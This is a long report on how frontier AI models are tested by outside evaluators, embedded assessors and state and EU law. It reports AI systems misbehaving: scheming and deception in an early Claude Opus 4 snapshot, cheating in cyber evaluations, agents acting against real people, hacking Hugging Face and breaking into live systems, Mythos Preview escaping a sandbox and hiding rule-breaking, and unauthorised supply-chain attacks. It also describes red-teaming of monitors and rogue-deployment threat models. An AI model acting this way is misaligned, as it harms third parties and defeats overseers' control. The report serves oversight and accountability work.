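|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | The model's standing instructions, a list of its safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | The methods and sample sizes of the developer's own tests | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports and transcripts | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the outside result |

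### Missed abilities and false alarms

Charnock and colleagues argue that better access reduces two kinds of error, the more serious of which is missing a dangerous capability. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so their results depend heavily on their skill at elicitation. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts do not, and the developer's own results can point testers to unexamined areas.

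The other error is a false alarm, in which testers conclude that a model has an ability it lacks. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who looked only at the scores could have mistaken some of this cheating for hacking skill. With more time and information, testers can rerun a surprising test and find out what happened.

The paper draws on other researchers' findings and does not measure how many more capabilities testers find at each access level. In AISI's auditing game, the blue team had close to AL3 access, and fine-tuning the models helped it more than looking inside them. The case for letting testers fine-tune is therefore the strongest, and a developer can allow this without giving them full white-box access.

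Deeper access also carries risks for the developer. Testers could use token probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. A tester's notes on how to defeat the safeguards would be valuable to criminals, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to carry out an attack. Testers who work with several developers might accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

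Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a tester does, and supervised rooms for reading documents. Some newer tools are less ready. Secure enclaves, for example, are protected computing environments that let testers run checks without seeing the underlying secrets, but everyone involved must still be online at once.

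### The record since GPT-4

The Alignment Research Center tested early versions of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 but could not fine-tune them. It could therefore report how the model performed with the center's prompts and tools, but not what a determined developer or attacker could have made the model do.

Governments began testing soon afterwards. By February 2024 AISI had started testing models before their release, and that April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly. They published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after its release, and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after its release. Customers therefore could not use the results before release, although the developers could.

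The time testers received in 2025 and 2026 varied widely. Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo found that the model seldom deceived, but warned that the model may have recognised the tests. METR later had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI has the longest public record of any government tester. The British government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit the companies to work with it, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind. In 2025, AISI examined a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before the model's release. In 2026, a few weeks after AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks.

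In the United States, the Trump administration had scrapped earlier security reviews of AI as too burdensome, but reconsidered after Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI now tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, though when these agreements began, it was unclear what standards it would apply. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing these abilities in August 2026. Some weeks later, the government had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether the tests give a pass or fail result at all.

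The two governments can also test a model without asking its developer if anyone can download its weights. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. AISI separately estimated that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Testers have full access to a model with public weights, but usually only after the weights are published, when attackers have them too.

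### When outsiders find something new

Much of this work has confirmed what developers had already said. For example, AISI's tests of Mythos Preview supported Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking ability. AISI ran the tests on its own simulated networks, so the results are much stronger evidence than a review of Anthropic's data would have been.

A developer can also confirm an outside tester's findings. Charnock and colleagues note that when METR tested an OpenAI model in 2025, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. METR would have learned from this check if it had missed something OpenAI knew about. But METR had to trust the attestation, so it could not use it to check OpenAI's honesty.

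Outside testers have also made discoveries, often about a model's behaviour or safeguards. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research found so much scheming and deception in an early snapshot that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent when customers were already using it. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them. In February 2026, AISI described an automated attack that could get past the safeguards of even the best-defended AI systems.

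It is harder to find a public case in which outsiders discovered a dangerous capability before release and the developer had missed it. SecureBio came close when its harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test showed an improvement in o3 that OpenAI's version had not shown, but SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report.

Outsiders may have made other such discoveries that never became public. A tester tells the developer first, and the developer may then rerun its own tests and report the result in the system card without naming the tester who noticed it. Safeguards are also easier for outsiders to check than capabilities. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, and a tester can often find one with prompts alone. Showing that a developer has underestimated a model's capabilities usually takes new tasks, better tools and a lot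 of computing power, and the developer has more of all three.

Outside testers can also miss things that the developer's staff see. Mythos Preview escaped onto the internet during Anthropic's internal testing, but outside partners found no new way for it to escape a properly configured sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs. The two environments may not have been equally secure, but someone who read only the partners' report would have been much less worried than Anthropic was.

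### A few days or a few weeks

The European code of practice treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. They argue that in three weeks or less, testers can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but can rarely design new tests, build better scaffolds or rerun tests that went wrong.

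In 2024, the AI Security Institute described a system in which light automated tests come first and more intensive ones follow if the results are surprising or worrying. The light tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a written report. Standard tests, which include some work by experts, take another one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests take several weeks more. A week is barely enough for the light tests. Even with 20 business days, a worrying result at each stage could push the most thorough tests past the release date, so testers are least likely to finish testing the models that most need careful study.

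To give testers a longer window, a developer has to delay its release or hand over an earlier version of the model. If it hands over an earlier version, the model may change so much in the following weeks that the results no longer apply. OpenAI partly solved this problem in its arrangement with SecureBio by sending updated versions along the way.

Outside testing takes money and expertise as well as time. In July 2026, AISI found that models can do more in cyber tests when given more computing power, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester with plenty of time but a small budget could therefore underestimate a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, so developers releasing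 models in the same month may compete for the same testers.

Testers also have to consider what a model can learn about them. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of its operators and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. A model that can recognise a particular tester could, in principle, behave differently for that tester than for its developer or users.

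### Depending on the developer

Without a law that requires access, outside testers work at the developer's invitation. The developer decides which organisations to invite, which version of the model they get, what they can do with it and when they start. The Frontier Model Forum presents this as a way to get useful results, since companies can match the depth of a test to the risk. That is sensible for a model far below any threshold, but the developer also judges how far below the model is. If it underestimates the model's capabilities, it could order too little outside testing.

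Testers have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because they cannot do their main work without access. Developers also depend on testers to some extent, since a company gains little from the approval of a tester that nobody trusts, and Anthropic did publish Apollo's advice against releasing the early snapshot of Opus 4. Still, a reader cannot know what a tester decided not to ask for or chose to word more gently.

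Confidentiality agreements can give developers control over what the public learns. METR disclosed that its 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publication. Developers need some control over publication because a report could reveal trade secrets or a way around the safeguards, but they could also use that control to delay or soften criticism. An agreement could limit this by letting the developer remove only specified kinds of information and letting the tester say publicly that something was removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

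### When testing causes harm

A realistic hacking test gives a capable model an attacker's tools and sometimes internet access. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well beyond the task it had set. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and rethinking how it designs tests.

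According to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after Claude models broke into live systems. It restarted the tests about a month later with new safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's Critical threshold, in early September, while AISI's riskiest tests were still paused. AISI published one result about the model on 28 September, more than three weeks after launch. It found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other programs depend on.

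The new precautions could also make tests less informative. AISI had given agents internet access because real attackers have it. A sealed network prevents a model from harming outsiders, but also from looking up newly published flaws or downloading tools. Testers can copy some of these resources into the network, but this takes considerable effort, and they have to guess in advance which ones the model would use.

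### The dispute over who tests first

In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their general release. The government had also temporarily stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The effect on British testing became public in September. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access quickly.

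On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official gave two reasons: the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and "they're American companies". Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

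The American argument has some force, because a model that can quickly find flaws in widely used software threatens government systems until someone fixes those flaws, and every extra organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. But testers already have too little time, and testing in sequence leaves later testers with even less. If a developer allows three weeks for outside tests and American testers take the first two, British testers have one week left. For anyone outside the US government, American tests are also a poor substitute for British ones, because the framework behind the American tests is secret, while AISI publishes many of its findings.

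On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the report and added that neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives had immediately commented. The reversal does not require developers to give AISI access.

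AISI has since published results for OpenAI's newest models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2 December 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had ever built. AISI will need a harder network to measure how much further the next model can go.

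## Outside assessors who work inside the companies

Outside testers often receive a model after the developer's staff have begun using it, and they test it away from the company's own systems. Testing through an interface can show that a model is able to slip a harmful change into a program, but not whether anyone at the company would notice the change before it took effect. In January 2025, METR argued that models can be dangerous before the public gets them, so testing before release does not adequately manage the risk.

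An embedded assessment lets outsiders examine the company as well as the model. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, describe it as an arrangement in which independent evaluators usually work in the company's offices and have about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who assess similar risks. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

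An assessor who works inside the company and finds something odd can ask the engineer who built the system. The company can also show the assessor sensitive material that it would never send elsewhere. If something goes wrong later, the assessor already knows the systems and can start investigating at once.

An outside tester usually gets much less access than an embedded assessor. In its ordinary test of Claude Mythos 5.1, before the model's release in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model through an interface and could read its reasoning. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. An embedded assessor could have checked Anthropic's answers against the company's internal records.

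### The first engagements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems in March 2026. By the end of October it had taken part in three more, two of them with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI safely even when the AI may be working against its users.

| Company and subject | Assessors | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, monitoring of its internal AI agents | One | Three weeks, reported in March | Covered only some of the monitoring systems |
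| OpenAI, monitoring of its internal AI agents | Two | 21 July to 11 August | Covered the system only as it stood on 21 July |
| OpenAI, a hacking incident | Three | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | OpenAI set the dates to examine, and the assessors could not run the model involved |
| Anthropic, how much AI speeds up its research | Equivalent of two and a half full-time staff | 12 August to 29 October | No unrestricted access, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

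A member of Anthropic's staff started the March collaboration. METR's researcher played a misbehaving model and tried to defeat the software that monitors for misbehaviour. According to METR (2026), the researcher succeeded with only modest effort, but Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored their notes and brainstorming. The nearest equivalent in a model is its written reasoning, and METR thought models of the time would find the monitors very hard to defeat. A tester outside the company could not have found the weaknesses or learned why they mattered less than they first seemed to.

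*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise at OpenAI. Rein and Kaufman could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle switch the monitoring off. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

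OpenAI was already expanding the system during those three weeks, so the findings do not show how well it works now. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI told METR it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that METR had not checked this. METR would have to return to OpenAI to check the fixes.

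The other OpenAI engagement followed an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first invited the assessors for two days. It invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR says the extra data greatly strengthened its report.

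OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned repairs from METR's review. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day. METR had not seen that account in advance and did not try to confirm it, so METR's involvement is not an endorsement of OpenAI's version.

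### Four companies share their internal models

METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together from 16 February to 16 March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It tested their models through an interface and did not embed staff in each company. The companies gave METR access to the most capable models they had internally at the time, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving.

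METR assessed how dangerous the AI inside each company was during a four-week period, rather than at a release, and included AI that the public might never use.

METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means to start one, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to start one that would survive serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

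The companies could not veto the report, but they could remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that several interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Each company could also withdraw unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its information.

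Companies could leave silently, which makes the list of participants hard to interpret. A company that expected an embarrassing result would have had the strongest reason to leave. If a fifth company had joined and then dropped out, the published report could look the same. But some of the four might never have joined without the right to leave silently, and METR would then have tested fewer internal models or none.

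METR was unusually open about how its relationships with the companies affected its work. It said it was slow to object to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were not especially relevant and that it could not firmly defend. It stands by its conclusions, but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### A disagreement about a threshold

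In May, METR (2026) compared what Anthropic's February risk report said about the risks of automating AI research with the evidence behind it, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

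METR reviewed two parts of the August risk report on quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact or block the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's power to block the review still limits what readers can infer from it, because they would never have seen a blocked review.

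For the part on automated research, METR spent eleven weeks with the company's data and staff. It saw results from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence came from an index that combines many benchmark scores.

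| Method | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

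Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of the unreleased internal models make that explanation much less plausible, and no outsider could have obtained those scores without the company's help.

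The disagreement concerned a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, the point at which AI makes its progress about twice as fast. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

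In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not relied on its observations of current ones.

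METR and Anthropic had similar numbers and disagreed mainly about how to describe them. If an estimate of 1.97 is equally likely to be too high or too low, there is nearly an even chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance but does not make it small. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty that mattered most to the decision. Readers learned of that uncertainty only because an outsider had seen the private version.

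Self-assessment likely has this weakness even when a company is honest, because someone inside has to decide whether an uncertain estimate crosses the threshold, and one answer is more convenient than the other. METR's evidence did not prove Anthropic wrong, because the plausible range ran from well below the threshold to well above it. A company could reduce the problem by deciding in advance how much uncertainty it will tolerate, for example by treating a threshold as crossed once there is a 20% chance that it has been.

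METR also published its review late, 113 days after the date of the models it assessed, and Anthropic had released several newer models in the meantime. The review was a useful check on the company's reasoning, but it could not affect how Anthropic used the July models during those months.

Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's argument. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR. That is better than having to trust Anthropic, because METR took no payment and has no product to sell. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic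 for allowing the investigation and wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

### What the chief executives promised

Embedded assessment became a public commitment in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in an essay that the company would host embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Charnock and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators access like that of employees, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. General support does not commit a company to a date, an assessor or a level of access.

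Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead a team to test models, safeguards and alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

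On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to that of employees. It was also working with SecureBio and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. This is clearly better than the terms METR had agreed for the misalignment review before the announcement. But the November report showed that a company without a veto can still remove most of the evidence.

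There is less public evidence that OpenAI has acted on its promise. By early November, METR had published two pieces of work from inside the company, but it had begun both before Altman's commitment. OpenAI may have other assessments under way that it has not announced, but so far outsiders can confirm only that it has allowed short, narrow engagements, not that it has begun to provide the broader access Altman promised.

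### Conditions for a credible assessment

"Access like that of employees" is ambiguous, because a junior engineer and a head of security see very different parts of a company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, tried to define such access in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on the same day as the Accenture announcement. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that stand to gain from such work, but the conditions would also rule out some easy ways for them to profit from it. Charnock and colleagues made more detailed recommendations the same month.

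| Question | AI Evaluator Forum | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access should evaluators match? | Senior employees who do comparable risk assessments | Employees who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers |
| Can the company refuse a request? | Yes, to protect the data of customers and other third parties | Yes, if it has a specific reason and shares it |
| How long should the work last? | Not specified | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
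| What can the company remove from a report? | Only specified kinds of sensitive information, through a time-limited process | Only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators say whether it matters to their conclusions |
| Who hears about serious problems? | The company's board, directly from the evaluators | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body |
| What else do evaluators need? | No other significant business with the company, and protection from retaliation | Legal protection, and public reports at least every three months |

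The Forum also wants several organisations at each company, all free to explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Charnock and colleagues put more weight on what happens after a finding. They want the developer to publish which recommendations it accepts and how it will carry them out. That would have helped with the weaknesses at OpenAI that METR could not recheck.

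Accenture does not seem to meet the Forum's condition about other business. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better, but neither exists yet. METR comes much closer to meeting the condition, although its recent assessments fell short on others, such as continuous work and freedom from broad redactions.

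Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed describing such differences with four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), based on how much confidence an audit should give. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

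A scale like this would stop companies from using the word "independent" for very different kinds of scrutiny. Most of the 2026 engagements were closest to the lowest level, because they were short, narrow and dependent on information the companies chose to provide. METR examined more during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but still could not look wherever it wanted. An assessor who sees only what a company offers can catch poor reasoning, as METR did in May, but would need something like unannounced requests or logs that the company cannot alter to catch deliberate concealment.

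### Objections and replies

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that critics were already questioning the science of AI evaluation and the evaluators' independence when Amodei and Altman made their commitments. Brookings, an American research institute, stated one concern in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An assessor can spend months in a company's offices and still be unable to support a conclusion.

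In the investigation at OpenAI, for example, the assessors had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also could not run the model that had taken part in the attack, so they could not test their explanations of its behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR now wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, and search the training data for signs of similar behaviour. Experiments that remove part of the training data could then show whether that part had caused the problem.

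Better access would still leave some questions open. METR had plenty of data on Anthropic's research, and its estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An embedded assessor who wants to know whether a model can help make a biological weapon must rely on the same uncertain tests and small trials as the developer. Access helps more with facts the company already holds, such as which checkpoint it tested, how many attempts it made, and whether it left out a worrying result. So far, none of the four embedded assessments has checked such facts about a developer's biology tests.

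Critics also say that assessors who rely on a company's goodwill cannot be independent. METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. That is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million that donors committed to METR in the six months to August. METR therefore depends on the companies less for money than for access, which only they can give.

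During the OpenAI investigation, METR's staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and METR says this influenced its decisions about editing and redaction. Having several assessors at each company would reduce this pressure, because a company would find it harder to drop all of them for reaching the same unwelcome conclusion. Fixed contracts and pooled funding would also help, but a company could still decline to renew a voluntary arrangement.

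Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded assessors pose a greater risk of leaks, because they are likely to come across more trade secrets than remote testers, sometimes by accident. They suggest keeping the assessors away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before joining a rival. But working on site also lets the company keep sensitive files on its own machines, which is an advantage because attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of the keys it uses to access public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information.

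Some of these protections would make it harder to find assessors. A specialist who could earn far more at an AI company may not want a job that bars them from working at one afterwards. Assessors also need to understand how leading models are trained and how tests of them go wrong, and the developers employ most of the people with recent experience of this.

Very few people have done this work so far. Placing a team of six at each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, while METR's eleven-week assessment used the equivalent of two and a half people. Placing three such teams from different organisations at each company would take 72. Large consulting firms could supply staff more quickly than non-profits can, but they are also the most likely to have other business with AI companies. A strict rule on independence would therefore exclude some of the people who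 could join these teams soonest.

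## Legal duties to test, report and be audited

Outside testers and embedded assessors still work mostly at the developer's invitation. But three American states and the European Union now have laws about dangerous capabilities in the most powerful models, and the US government has a voluntary scheme for testing how well models can hack. The state laws require developers to explain and report their own tests but don't specify what those tests must be. Only the European rules come close to requiring an outside test before release.

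| Rules | Who they cover | Main duties | Who checks | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report risk assessments at release, send the state summaries of internal-use risk | State emergency office and attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
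| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Publish a framework and transparency reports, report incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats by some accounts | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same developers as California | California's duties plus an annual audit | Independent auditor, state emergency agency, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Most duties start 1 January 2027, framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
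| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", usually those above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce risks, report to the EU, usually bring in outside evaluators | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Models that the director of the National Security Agency designates for their hacking ability | None, but developers can offer early access | Federal agencies | None | Tests finalised in August, still unpublished in September |

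### What the state laws make developers disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law deals with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To count, the incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

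This definition leaves out some of the dangers that developers test for. Automated AI research would count only if it led to one of the listed events. A model that helps a human hacker may also fall outside the definition if the hacker stays in charge of the attack.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, uses third parties to assess risk, and manages the risks of internal use. The law does not specify any tests or thresholds. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably comply with the law even if its framework gave outside testers very little to do.

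The framework still has some legal force, because a developer that ignores its own published rules breaks the law. If a company promises to test every model for biological risk before wide internal use and then fails to test one, the attorney general can take it to court. The company can rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public may learn of a weaker rule only after the company starts using it.

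SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far third parties took part, no later than the day it deploys a new model. A system card is enough, so the law made a duty of what the leading companies already did. It doesn't require the details that Reed and colleagues found missing from the 2025 reports, such as what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Deployment includes giving a model to selected partners, so Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April would have counted. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

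The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This could deter a company from inventing or hiding a result. It would probably do little about a disagreement like the one between METR and Anthropic over whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of research, because both sides could defend their wording.

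### Internal use and incidents

SB 53 also covers models before their release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the California State Assembly, the bill originally made these assessments public and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The final version made the summaries confidential and, according to the National Law Review, capped penalties at $1 million per violation.

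The duty to send summaries has some weaknesses. A company that has assessed nothing since its last summary has nothing to send, although its framework must explain how it assesses internal use. The summary need not name a model or include test scores. The law requires the emergency office to review incident reports and keep the internal-use summaries secure, but doesn't require it to check whether the summaries are right.

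Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Office of Emergency Services' page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and the public can submit these reports.

Finding a dangerous ability does not count as an incident under this law, and neither does most of the alarming behaviour that developers have described. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mythos Preview's escape onto the internet would probably not have qualified,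 because nobody was hurt and it happened in a test in which a simulated user had told the model to try. The model's rare attempts to hide rule-breaking during ordinary work come closer to qualifying, but how much they raised the risk is debatable.

Outsiders do not yet know how many incidents developers have reported. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a list of reports that agencies owe the legislature, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual account of them, which will be anonymised.

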